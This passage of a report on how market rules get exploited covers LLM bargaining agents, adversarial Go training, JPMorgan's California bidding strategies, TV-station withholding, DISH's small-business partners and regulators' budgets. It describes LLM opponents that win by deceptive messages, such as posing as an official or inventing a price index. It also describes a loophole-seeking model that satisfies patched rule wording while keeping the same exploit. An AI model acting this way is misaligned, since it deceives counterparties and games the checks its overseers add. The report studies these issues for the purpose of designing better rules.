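| Splitting 100 | 40 | 20.3–22.0 | 39.1–65.0 |
| First-price auction | 30 | 4.5–14.5 | 16.8–29.2 |
| Trade | 40 | 17.9–29.1 | 36.8–60.3 |
| Joint project | 40 | 14.5–21.0 | 30.0–70.0 |

Outside the auction, if the opponent's profit is above 40, the target lost money, although it could have refused the deal and ended with zero. In the joint project, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it.

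GPT-5.2 was harder to exploit, but it still lost 13.1 on average in the splitting game, while its opponent earned 39.1. These averages imply that GPT-5.2 refused a deal in about seven of 20 games and lost about 20 in each of the others. Both sides were the same model, so the opponent's advantage came from searching against a target that did not change.

The opponent mostly won through its messages. In the splitting game, it claimed that the display had swapped the two shares, so an offer of 5 was really 95. In the auction, it posed as an official and announced that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the trade, it invented a price index. Simulating the payment rules alone would not have revealed these tactics. A designer could block such messages by allowing only numerical offers, but then honest traders couldn't explain themselves.

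The researchers then hardened the targets by giving each one the games in which it had done worst, asking it to write short notes on its mistakes, and adding the notes to its instructions. In the splitting game, the targets' average results had ranged from −25 to −2.4. Against the same opponent, the hardened targets earned between 1.6 and 9.3, still well below the 20 that an even split would have given them.

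The paper reports no figures for hardened targets against new opponents. It reports only that, in preliminary tests, most still did well after the opponent searched again, while a minority needed more rounds of hardening. Each repaired Go program also did well against the attacker it had practised on, so the reported gains are weak evidence of how the targets would do against a new attacker.

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) tested frozen strategies written by language models against an attacker that repeatedly revised its own. Performance fell in the early rounds for all eight methods of writing the strategies, and the paper concludes that ten rounds are enough to estimate the loss for most of them. Those estimates may be too low, because the separate Go attacker's results also levelled off even though a stronger attack existed.

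### Patches that fix the score

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five rule systems and also counted the constraints that a second model wrote to close the loopholes.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Constraints added | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
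| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Many of the constraints fixed the score but left the loophole open. They ruled out the visible feature that had earned the points, and the trained model then wrote plans that obeyed the new wording but worked the same way. This happened with both drug patents and credit cards.

Clara gained $14.40 on average by bidding for one licence instead of two. If the designer responds by requiring her to make a second bid of at least $20, that bid costs her 40 × (20/100)² = $1.60 on average, so she still gains $12.80. Charging each winner the amount of the bids it displaces would instead remove the gain.

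Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between loopholes and patches does not stabilize, but their long runs only partly support this. The number of loopholes kept rising, but later plans never beat the early high scores, so the patches seem to have reduced the gains from seeking loopholes. In four of the five systems, no plan in the last round obeyed all the constraints, and in the airline system one of six did. With only six plans per round, these results can't show whether any rule had become secure. A rule with dozens of added constraints might also forbid conduct that its designers wanted to allow.

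### Changing the regulator's choice of rules

Participants can also influence which rules the designer picks. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, studied two players, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator can choose among eight sets of rules, which differ in whether the players know each other's cost of delay, whether they may send messages, and whether there is a deadline. The regulator works out which models the players would choose under each set and picks the one with the fairest result:

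fairness = 1 − 4 × (Alice's share − 0.5)²

An even split scores 1, and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. In the paper's main example, the players can choose among four models, and the fairest rules allow messages, hide the costs of delay and set no deadline. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob may use too.

| Situation | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
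| Before the release | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After the release, if the regulator keeps the rules | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| After the release, if the regulator picks the fairest rules again | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bob would lose a fifth of his payoff. The regulator therefore switches to rules that ban messages and reveal the costs of delay. Neither player then uses the model, but Alice's payoff is 0.03 higher than before the release and Bob's is 0.04 lower.

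Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 cases. Making a new model available often helped one player and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither player used it. If the regulator kept its old rules, it did worse on its objective in about 40% of cases. They recommend that regulators revise rules as technology changes. In the example, revising the rules protects Bob from a larger loss, but it also gives Alice slightly more than she would get if the regulator did nothing. If the regulator could ban the new model, the original result would stand.

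The size of the effect depends on payoffs that the researchers estimated from simulated games. The formula printed in the paper adds one number for the rules to another for the pair of models. Taken literally, it means players would choose the same models under every set of rules, and a new model would never change the regulator's ranking. The paper's tables show that both change, so the calculation must have included something the printed formula leaves out.

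### When a contest settles and when it cycles

A contest converges if the two sides reach an equilibrium. Ann and Ben's first-price auction converges almost at once, because bidding half of one's value is the best response both to a rival who bids their full value and to one who bids half of it.

A contest cycles if the two sides' answers lead back to where they started. In an invented example, a tax office can audit only one of two deductions each year. When it audits travel, firms claim for equipment, and when it audits equipment, they claim for travel. More computing power would not help either side, because the best answer is already obvious. The office can end the cycle by choosing at random, so that firms risk an audit whichever deduction they claim. Li and Deng's players could not randomise, which is partly why they kept adjusting.

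The nine rounds in Go differed from both patterns. Each defender could beat the earlier attackers, and the ninth attacker could beat every earlier defender, so neither side returned to an old strategy. But the attackers kept finding new variations on the cyclic attack. These variations look much alike to human players, but KataGo had to learn them largely one by one.

Old attacks stopped working partly because the defenders kept practising on examples from every earlier round. A regulator who drops an old safeguard when adding a new one loses this protection, and old exploits may work again.

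Contests are more likely to converge when a repair removes everything that an exploit depends on. The ban on early passing did this, and none of the next attacker's wins relied on the old exploit. Training on cyclic positions, by contrast, taught KataGo to handle particular examples. Convergence is also more likely when there are few possible strategies. In d'Eon and colleagues' two-bidder auctions, most training runs ended with neither bidder able to gain by changing strategy alone. New technologies and added clauses make convergence less likely because they give participants more to search.

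A contest can also end while exploits remain, if finding the next one would cost more than it would earn. Higher attack costs would therefore protect a market even if the designer never found the last flaw. We can't tell from win rates in Go when this would happen, because the attackers had no prize to weigh against what they spent on computing.

### How these games differ from real markets

KataGo is a player, and the rules of Go stayed the same throughout. The researchers repaired KataGo mainly by training it more, with no guarantee of what it would learn. By contrast, a market designer can rewrite the payment rule and sometimes prove that the exploit is gone. The Go results are therefore better evidence about repairs that rely on examples, such as a surveillance system trained on past manipulation, than about changes to how an auction sets its prices.

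Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour defenders. An attacker has few legal moves, the defending program is far better at the game than any human, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a market, the designer also has to keep its fixes from harming honest participants, and participants can use contracts, subsidiaries and other markets that are not part of the game.

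Other differences make attacks easier in Go than in a market. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of their target, and neither side had private information. A bidder can practice against published rules but not against its real rivals, and it may have only one chance to use its strategy.

The bargaining games had only two players, whose costs and values were the same in every game. The target could not check a claim with anyone else or refuse to deal with a liar again. A real company could look up the supposed price index or sue over a forged official notice. But the opponent tried only about 60 sets of instructions, and the games lasted only ten turns. A participant in a real market could spend months looking for a weakness.

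In Shapira and colleagues' setup, the regulator switches rules instantly and at no cost, Alice makes only one release, and Bob never releases a model in reply. A real regulator would need time to change the rules. Alice could meanwhile use the new model under the old rules, which in the example gives her 0.51 and Bob 0.40.

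## Case records: strategies found in real markets after the rules were published

In several rounds between September 2010 and November 2012, an energy-trading subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan exploited the rules of two American electricity markets and the market operators repaired them. The rounds resembled the laboratory contests in Go, but involved real money. JPMorgan later agreed to a detailed statement of facts, which is included in the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of wholesale electricity markets in the United States.

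### JPMorgan's bids in California and the Midwest

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs one electricity market for the next day and another for the same day. It normally pays power plant owners the market price. If that is less than an owner's bid, CAISO adds a "make-whole payment" so that an owner who bids in good faith doesn't lose money when the software schedules its plant.

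Each plant submits one price for the lowest output at which it can run, and other prices for electricity above that level. In 2010, the first price could be up to twice the plant's estimated cost, and the other prices could go as low as −$30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A negative price is an offer by the owner to pay CAISO to take the electricity.

JPMorgan had inherited the right to run several old gas plants in Southern California when it took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The rent was about $170 million a year, and the plants usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per MWh. To gain experience before the first of them came under its control in 2011, JPMorgan leased two more units at Huntington Beach. It tried various ways of bidding them for eight months and lost money. In September 2010, its traders started doing this:

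1. Ask for about $90 per MWh for the plant's minimum output, twice its estimated cost of $45.
2. Bid −$30 for everything above the minimum. This lowered the average price of the whole package, so the software often chose the plant for the next day.
3. On the day, offer to buy back the extra electricity at about 120% of the previous day's market price. The software often accepted and turned the plant down to its minimum.

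CAISO's formula for the make-whole payment included a factor for how much of the extra electricity the plant had actually produced. If the plant produced none, the factor was zero. The −$30 bids then had almost no effect on the payment, and CAISO paid the full $90 for the minimum output on top of the market price for the same electricity. JPMorgan therefore received roughly $120 per MWh for electricity that cost $45 to make. This is what one unit earned on September 22, 2010:

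| | |
|---|---|
| Sales in the next-day market | $143,930 |
| Electricity bought back on the day | −$71,968 |
| Fuel and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments. In October 2010, the bank forecast internally that using similar bids at all its California plants would earn $1.5 to $2.0 billion in profit through 2018, which it described as a "blue sky" estimate.

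CAISO's market monitors noticed the bids and questioned the traders in March and April 2011. The traders said they wanted CAISO to call on the plants, and they did not mention make-whole payments. On March 25, CAISO asked FERC to let it change the formula, and FERC made the change effective from that date. About a week later, JPMorgan began collecting $999 per MWh through a different rule. The table shows some of JPMorgan's other strategies in California.

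| Period | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Any price in every third hour, $73–98 in the hours between | The plant could not change output fast enough to stop in between, so CAISO paid $73–98 for those hours |
| April–June 2011 | −$30 late in the evening, then $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. in the next day's market | CAISO paid $999 while the plant slowed down, when the market price was about $12 |
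| April 2011 | $1 for grid-balancing services, then $999 for electricity on the day | The software turned the plant down too far to provide the services, and CAISO's staff paid $999 to turn it up again |
| From March 2012 | −$30 for the three hours before midnight, from plants that must run for 24 hours | CAISO paid twice the estimated cost for the next 21 hours |
| From March 2012 | Under $50, raised to $1,000 after notice that staff planned to call on the plant | A plant that staff call on normally receives its own bid if that is above the market price |

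JPMorgan used 12 strategies, ten of which it started after FERC's staff began investigating. The two operators changed their rules five times in response. In July 2013, JPMorgan paid $410 million, of which $285 million was a penalty and $125 million was returned profits. It agreed to the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

The settlement does not describe what testing CAISO did before launch. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), the formula took effect in April 2009, so the flaw had existed for 17 months when JPMorgan began to use it. FERC let CAISO recover about $52 million that the formula had overpaid to several sellers, including JPMorgan.

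A search before launch could probably have found the first strategy with little computation. CAISO knew the formula, the limits on bids and the plants' estimated costs. With the price for minimum output at its cap, only two numbers remain to be chosen, the bid for extra electricity and the buy-back price. Testing every combination of 100 values for each would take 10,000 simulated days. But the simulation would have to let the owner lose money at market prices and include the full payment formula, which a model of prices alone would omit.

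Finding the later strategies requires more realistic simulations. A simulation has to cover two consecutive days to show that the midnight bids and the 24-hour plants were profitable, because CAISO's software committed to one day's schedule before it had the next day's bids. For the strategies that relied on CAISO's staff, the simulation has to model what the staff would do when a plant was running too low.

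The Midwest operator had already closed one of these gaps. In February 2011, JPMorgan alternated low and high bids there, much as it had in California in January. The operator's system gave no make-whole payments for hours when a plant was only changing its output, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 that day. A designer can therefore find some exploits without simulation, by comparing its rules with those of similar markets. The experiment was also cheap for JPMorgan, which had made $27 million before rent from its first strategy. It could see from the operators' daily reports how their software had responded to each bid.

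In 2005, after the energy company Enron manipulated California's market, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power to punish any manipulation, whether or not it broke a specific rule. FERC did not think a better list of forbidden strategies would have solved the problem. It argued that without the broader power, regulators would have to "continually fight the last war".

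### Buying and holding back television stations

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal showed that no group of single-station owners in the US incentive auction could lie together and all profit. Neither this result nor the proof that honest bidding was best covered an owner with several stations.

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to explain what such an owner can do. Three stations compete for one remaining channel, so the FCC has to buy out two of them. The price starts at $900 million. One firm owns two of the stations, worth $300 million and $100 million to it, and a rival owns the third, worth $500 million to the rival.

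| | All bid honestly | The firm withholds its $300 million station |
|---|---|---|
| Price per station | $500 million | $900 million |
| Firm's profit | $600 million | $800 million |
| Rival's profit | $0 | $400 million |
| FCC pays | $1,000 million | $1,800 million |

If everyone bids honestly, the price falls until the rival leaves at $500 million and takes the channel. If the firm withholds its $300 million station, that station takes the channel at once and the price never falls. The strategy is most profitable when the withheld station would have earned little in the auction and the station for sale earns a lot. Before the auction, the FCC published the audience and interference score that determined each station's price, so owners could tell which of their stations to withhold.

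From 2011 to 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations, mostly on the edges of big cities. Many of the stations were failing businesses, but their scores tended to be high.

| Firm | Bought before the auction | Sold in the auction | Sold soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 for $55.9 million | 2 for $15.2 million | 7 for $27.0 million |
| NRJ | 15 for $245.3 million | 7 for $640.5 million | 7 for $94.5 million |
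| OTA | 23 for $78.7 million | 10 for $440.7 million | 12 for $38.4 million |

The number of unsold stations is weak evidence of withholding. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that a firm that only wanted to resell to the FCC would have tried to sell all its stations. But in their own simulations, the three firms sold an average of 18.7 stations if everyone bid honestly and 18.5 if owners withheld strategically. They actually sold 19, which fits both cases. The firms' choice of stations is better evidence. They owned 13 of the 20 stations that were most often essential to raising prices in the simulations, though this shows only that they had the opportunity to withhold strategically.

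The simulations suggest that withholding raised the FCC's payments to stations by 13.5%, or $334 million, for the amount of spectrum that the auction finally cleared. For the larger amount that the FCC first aimed for, withholding raised payments by 42.4%, or $6.7 billion. Owners needed to hold back only about 30 to 40 of the 498 stations whose owner had more than one station in the same market. The dollar amounts are probably too low, because the model predicted total payments of $2.8 billion and the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of this gap to their assumptions that every eligible station took part and that owners coordinated only within one market.

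A small gain for an owner can come with a large loss for the designer. In one simulated auction in Philadelphia, NRJ withheld a station worth $0.23 million. It gave up $40.6 million in profit on that station and gained $51.8 million on its other one, for a net gain of about $11 million. The FCC's bill for the city rose by $539 million, because the higher price also went to owners who had bid honestly. A designer who measures only regret would count the $11 million gain and miss the $539 million increase.

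The FCC had simulated in 2014 how many stations it would need to buy in each market. News reports had described investors buying stations since 2011, and a congressman asked the FCC about speculation in February 2014. But the FCC was more worried that too few stations would take part, and it welcomed outside investors because it expected them to be more willing to sell. Its limit on how many stations one company could own in a market was meant to protect competition for advertising, and it exempted low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48 stations that the three firms bought.

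Modeling station ownership would have revealed this strategy, and the ownership information was available before the auction. A model with one owner per station would have missed it regardless of computing power. Doraszelski and colleagues used estimated station values and published the first version of their paper while the auction was still running. Their simulations for the smaller target alone took 23,710 processor-days, or under a month on a thousand processors, which was affordable for a sale of this size. A firm had far less to compute because it only needed to study the cities where it owned stations.

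Doraszelski and colleagues propose a simple fix that would require an owner who withholds a station to also withhold all its higher-scoring stations in that market. In the simulations, this removed 71% to 89% of the extra cost. The auction closed in 2017 without such a rule, so nobody knows how owners would have responded. The simulations keep ownership fixed, but investors who knew the rule could have bought different stations or put them in separate companies. Another FCC auction centered on whether two companies were really separate.

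### DISH and its two small partners

In late 2014, the FCC began auctioning 1,614 licences in the AWS-3 frequency bands, which mobile networks use. To help small businesses compete, it offered a 15% discount to bidders with annual revenue below $40 million and 25% to those below $15 million. The revenue of any company that controlled a bidder also counted towards these limits. Bidders declared their revenue before the auction, and the FCC checked the winners' claims afterwards.

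The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017) describes how the satellite television company DISH took part. DISH's annual revenue of about $13 billion was far too high to qualify for a discount. It acquired 85% stakes in two new companies, SNR and Northstar, which their founders had set up 14 and 8 days before the application deadline. DISH provided about 98% of the money for their winning bids, and the three companies agreed to coordinate their bidding.

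A discount saves a bidder money and also lets it bid higher. Suppose a licence is worth $90 to DISH and $100 to a rival. Without discounts, the rival wins and pays about $90. A DISH partner with a 25% discount can bid up to $120 and still pay no more than $90, so it wins when the rival stops at $100, and pays $75. The licence goes to the company that values it less, and the government receives about $15 less than it would have without the discount.

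The three bidders could also mislead competitors, who could see how many others were bidding on a licence and how much they bid, but not who they were. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Probes $3 Billion Collusion Concern in FCC Spectrum Auction*, DISH bid on hundreds of licences early on and dropped out every time only its partners, SNR and Northstar, were left. DISH won nothing, while its partners won 702 licences with bids of $13.3 billion and asked for $3.3 billion in discounts. Other bidders complained that the pattern had suppressed competition. The FCC concluded that no bidder had shown either that it was harmed or that SNR and Northstar had broken antitrust law.

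After the winners' detailed applications became public, eight parties asked the FCC to refuse the discounts. The FCC found that DISH controlled both companies, SNR and Northstar. Their contracts stated in general terms that they ran their own businesses, but other clauses let DISH manage almost everything they did. The two companies also had a single 30-day chance to sell themselves to DISH, five years after receiving their licences, for their investment plus a fixed return. A small business had to wait the same five years before it could sell to a large one without paying the FCC a penalty.

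The FCC had described this exploit in 1994, long before the auction. In its published example of hidden control, a large investor lends a small bidder the money on easy terms and gives it a single well-timed chance to sell. The appeals court found the example "materially identical" to DISH's arrangement, so more search before the auction would have added little. The two companies had also disclosed their ties to DISH before bidding started, but the FCC left its full review until after the auction.

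The rules did not make clear how much influence an investor could have over a bidder. In an earlier auction, the FCC's staff had approved discounts for Denali Spectrum, which was 85% owned by a larger company, without explaining why. Harold Feld, who filed a legal brief supporting SNR and Northstar, argues in Wetmachine's *So What's This "Designated Entity" Thing* that DISH followed the letter of rules meant to help small companies raise money. A simulation could have shown the FCC how much a controlled bidder would gain, but not whether a court would count a particular contract as control.

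SNR and Northstar paid full price for some licences and defaulted on the rest, which brought initial penalties of $516 million. In 2017, the court agreed that DISH controlled them but ruled that the FCC should have given them a chance to change their contracts. In 2020, the FCC found that DISH still controlled both companies under the revised contracts and again refused the discounts (*In the Matter of Northstar Wireless, LLC, SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC*). A court later declined to reverse that decision, according to Multichannel News' *SNR Wireless*.

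In 2015, the FCC capped the discount a small business could receive in its auctions, restricted joint bidding and barred companies under common control from bidding separately. These rules limit what the strategy can earn, so the FCC no longer has to rely only on judging who controls each bidder.

Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B* reported that the AWS-3 licences the FCC sold in June 2026 were left over from the 2014 auction, and that DISH's partners had originally won most of them. Discounts in the 2026 sale came to only $541,250, according to the totals in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). The sale is weak evidence of how well the new rules work, since it was much smaller than the 2014 auction and the largest mobile companies won most of it. But it shows that reviewing bidders only after an auction can leave licences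 unused for years, in this case more than 11.

### Automated traders and AI agents

Computer programs have long profited from a stock exchange rule that was harmless when people traded by hand. Most exchanges process orders one at a time and fill the earliest first when several are at the same price. When news changes what a share is worth, every standing offer to trade it becomes out of date, and the fastest program can trade at the old price before the offer's owner withdraws it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence from London Stock Exchange data, including failed orders, that races to make these trades last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading.

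Eric Budish and colleagues proposed collecting all the orders from a short interval and clearing them together at one price, so that traders gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. However, prices then cannot react to news between clearings. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batch clearing to continuous trading in 2020, trading conditions improved for small and medium-sized companies, but individual investors in smaller stocks lost more to faster traders.

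Trading in periodic auctions grew after European regulators capped "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of prices on the open market. This looks much like the trading that the caps were meant to limit, which suggests that some traders had moved to the auctions.

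These traders used fast conventional programs, and none of the three case records describes an AI agent finding the strategy. Xiao and colleagues' agents came closer because they found two unknown flaws in smart contracts that were in use, but they exploited the flaws only on private copies. This shows that an AI agent can find an unknown exploit in a real mechanism, but not that one has profited from it against real opponents, so it is thin evidence about live markets.

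It is unclear whether AI agents have found such strategies in advertising auctions or prediction markets. Market data can show that an account traded profitably, but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent chose the trades. FERC could describe JPMorgan's intentions because it had the bank's spreadsheets, presentations and emails.

Public evidence also takes years to appear. FERC published JPMorgan's settlement almost three years after the first bids, and the peer-reviewed study of the incentive auction came out eight years after the auction closed. If the same delays apply, strategies that AI agents find in 2026 may not become public until 2029 or later.

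### Exploits that leave no record

The three cases are all failures of pre-launch search, so they cannot show how often it succeeds. When a designer finds an exploit before launch and changes the rule, a regulator or court has nothing to investigate. For example, we cannot tell from the record of JPMorgan's bids how many other exploits, if any, CAISO caught in testing.

The records also leave out exploits that nobody noticed. Market monitors had good reason to question a plant that asked for $999 when the market price was $12, but they would have had less reason to question one that made a few dollars more than it should have. FERC's published list of cases that ended in penalties includes a 2023 settlement in which two power companies returned $2.97 million to CAISO, but it can't include strategies that FERC staff and the market operators missed. A participant that uses a strategy rarely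 or spreads it over several accounts is less likely to appear on the list.

Legal categories also affect what enters the record. FERC treated JPMorgan's bids as fraud, and the FCC treated DISH's partners as ineligible for a discount. No regulator had to rule on whether owners withheld television stations, and the evidence that they did comes from an academic model.

Failed attempts rarely become public either. In October 2010, JPMorgan learned that the Midwest operator had scheduled one of its plants for the last four hours of a Sunday. The bank then changed the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and raised its price for most of Monday from $80 to $1,000 per MWh. The operator's software would have kept the plant running, and the operator would have paid about $2.5 million for electricity that took $123,000 of gas to produce. A member of the operator's staff prevented this. This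 attempt became public because FERC was investigating the bank's other bids.

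## Figures on money, models and time: who can afford equal search

JPMorgan's traders found their first California strategy after eight months of bids that lost money. Trading firms now have enough computing power to do much of that trial and error in simulation, and they are buying more.

### What trading firms spend

Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,500 employees, has signed two of the largest known computing contracts. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out data centres for AI, announced in April that the firm had committed about $6 billion to use its computers. In September, Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of a five-year contract with CoreWeave's competitor Crusoe, worth an average of $2.6 billion a year. Jane Street can afford these contracts. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking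 Haul* (2026) put its 2025 trading revenue at $39.6 billion, more than any bank's, though the rising value of its stakes in private companies also lifted its profits.

Other trading firms are also investing in computing power. In October 2026, McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* collected the firms' own descriptions of their computers. XTX Markets has over 25,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI, up from 20,000 in 2024. Quadrature, a smaller firm, has 2,000. PYMNTS's *Wintermute Eyes $1 Billion AI Investment in Shift From Crypto* (2026) reports that Wintermute, a London firm known for trading cryptocurrencies, plans to invest $1 billion in fast trading and AI data centres.

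These firms mainly want to predict prices, for instance by training models on satellite images and other messy data, so these sums are not search budgets in the sense used here. No public figure shows how much computing the firms use to study market rules, but they could easily divert some to it. The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go took about 6,600 GPU-days on an older chip. XTX has enough GPUs to repeat them in about six hours, and Quadrature could do it in a little over three days.

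### What regulators spend

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked for $410 million for fiscal 2027, 12% more than in 2026. Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) quotes a letter in which the chairman, Michael Selig, argued that the agency must invest in its own technology. The $410 million has to cover everything the CFTC does, and equals about four days of Jane Street's trading revenue.

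| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | $410 million, requested for 2027 | The whole agency |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law | $427 million, requested for 2027 | The whole agency |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading | $2.08 billion, proposed for 2027 | The whole agency |
| Jane Street | $2.6 billion a year on average | One contract for cloud computing |

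The SEC figure comes from Bloomberg's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026), which also reports that the agency spent $2.2 billion in 2025. The FTC published its own request. Only a fraction of each total can go to testing new rules.

FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* quotes a Democratic member of Congress who said the agency has lost 20% of its staff since the end of fiscal 2024. Selig, the chairman, replied that new software lets the agency monitor its markets more efficiently than before. The agency's published inventory lists three uses of AI. Its 2027 request includes an extra $11 million for the division that handles data and AI, about as much as Jane Street's Crusoe contract costs in a day and a half. Better monitoring would also do little for pre-launch search, because it catches a strategy only after somebody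 has used it.

Meanwhile, the CFTC has more to check. *The facts speak* (2026), from the futures industry's trade association FIA, reports that the number of contracts listed for trading has risen 167% since 2024. The CFTC oversaw between 12 and 18 exchanges for nearly three decades, and it now oversees 23, with 13 more applications pending. Exchanges can certify many new contracts themselves, and CFTC staff then analyse whether the contracts meet the law. The exchanges are therefore the designers, and a shrinking public staff reviews the work of a growing number of them. FIA has an interest in a well-funded regulator, since its members depend on quick approvals, but its counts come from the CFTC's budget documents.

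Tax authorities face similar constraints. A House bill for fiscal 2027 would give the Internal Revenue Service $3.6 billion for technology and operations, $446 million more than in 2026, but cut its enforcement budget by $1.4 billion, according to the *FY27 Financial Services and General Government Summary* from House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the cut. More technology could help the agency find tax schemes, but it would have fewer people to act on them.

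### How much search would be worth paying for

A participant has reason to spend as much on search as it expects to gain, while a designer that counted everyone's losses would usually spend more. In the simulated Philadelphia auction, one owner gained about $11 million by withholding a television station, while the FCC's bill rose by $539 million.

Suppose a mechanism contains one exploit with those stakes. Each unit of search costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the exploit, and some participant will certainly find it if the designer does not.

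| Designer's spending | Chance of missing the exploit | Average loss from the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 37% | $197 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $26 million |
| $6.3 million | 0.2% | $1 million |

Once a regulator has spent $6.3 million on search, another $10,000 would prevent less than $10,000 of losses. Stopping at $1 million would save $5.3 million but lose almost $200 million on average. The participant also has good reason to search, since each $10,000 buys a 1% chance of gaining $11 million.

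Regulators don't decide their spending this way, because Congress sets their budgets and the savings from a better rule go to taxpayers or consumers. Charging participants fees could tie budgets more closely to those savings. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*, fees on securities transactions have historically brought in more than the SEC's annual appropriation. But Congress still sets how much the SEC may spend, so a busier market doesn't automatically pay for more testing.

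For a single large auction, the computing is affordable. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, the 23,710 processor-days that Doraszelski and colleagues used to simulate withholding in the US incentive auction would cost about $28,000. Training one strategic bidder on the full auction would take roughly 500 processor-years and cost about $220,000. Repeating the training 100 times to search for an equilibrium would cost $22 million. That is about 0.1% of the $19.8 billion that wireless carriers paid, but twice the increase that the CFTC wants for its data division.

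The CFTC is therefore probably short mainly of people. A simulator is useful only if someone knows the industry well enough to decide what goes into it, and someone has to judge which of the strategies it finds are real. Jane Street earned about $11 million in trading revenue per employee in 2025, so it can pay such people far more than the CFTC can, whose entire budget is about $630,000 per employee.

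### Platforms have the opposite problem

Some designers have more computing power than any participant. CoreWeave rents computers to both Meta and Jane Street, and Meta's contract is worth $35 billion through 2032, almost six times as much as Jane Street's (The Next Web, 2026). Meta sells advertising by auction, and no advertiser is likely to outspend it on search. Google also runs advertising auctions, and it supplies cloud computing to trading firms, including Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading (McMurray).

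A platform also has records of past bids and can change its rules without asking a legislature, so it can test a new rule on a small share of its auctions and withdraw it if something goes wrong. An agency that sells a band of spectrum once cannot test its rules this way.

A platform may have no reason to fix some exploits. If a strategy cuts the platform's revenue, the money saved by closing it pays for the search, but the platform may lose nothing when one advertiser profits at another's expense. Platforms also gain from some flaws, as in the auctions where a seller mixes fake bids into its reports. Platforms therefore use their computing power to protect their own interests, and advertisers may need someone else to check the rules for them.

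Exchanges fall between these extremes. An established exchange earns fees on every trade and can afford a technical staff, while a newly registered one may list contracts that firms like Jane Street can analyse more thoroughly than it can.

### A two-month head start

Money matters less when everyone can rent the same AI model, and a developer can give designers an advantage by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this for computer security in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and more than 40 other organisations, which used it for defensive work. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. The selected organisations therefore had about two months to find flaws before the public had a comparable model from Anthropic.

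In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company is gradually shifting its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

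In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) was much less impressed. He noted that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, criticised Anthropic for withholding the details, and denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The model's perfect score on the newest smart contracts doesn't settle that dispute, because it measured how well the model writes exploits. But both accounts agree that finding flaws went much faster than repairing them, and the head start doesn't help with flaws that are still open when the model reaches the public.

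A two-month head start would help a designer more before launch, when repairs are easier, than after the rule is in force. Changing it then can take longer than two months, because a regulator may have to propose the change and consult the industry.

A programme like this for market designers would also be harder to limit to one side. Glasswing chose organisations for their work on software security. A bank might qualify because it runs critical software, but also trade in the markets whose rules a regulator was testing with the model. Each expansion of the programme would add more such organisations.

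### What renting the same model leaves out

Trading firms use private models as well as ones that anyone can rent. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reports that they are expanding their own AI laboratories, and McMurray notes that they train their own language models. A regulator may not know what those private models can do.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, training a model specifically to seek loopholes added little to what the model could find without that training. A better search method made a much larger difference in the learned auctions, and a designer can copy a published method for free. But neither study tested a firm's private model, and a firm that found a better method would have little reason to publish it.

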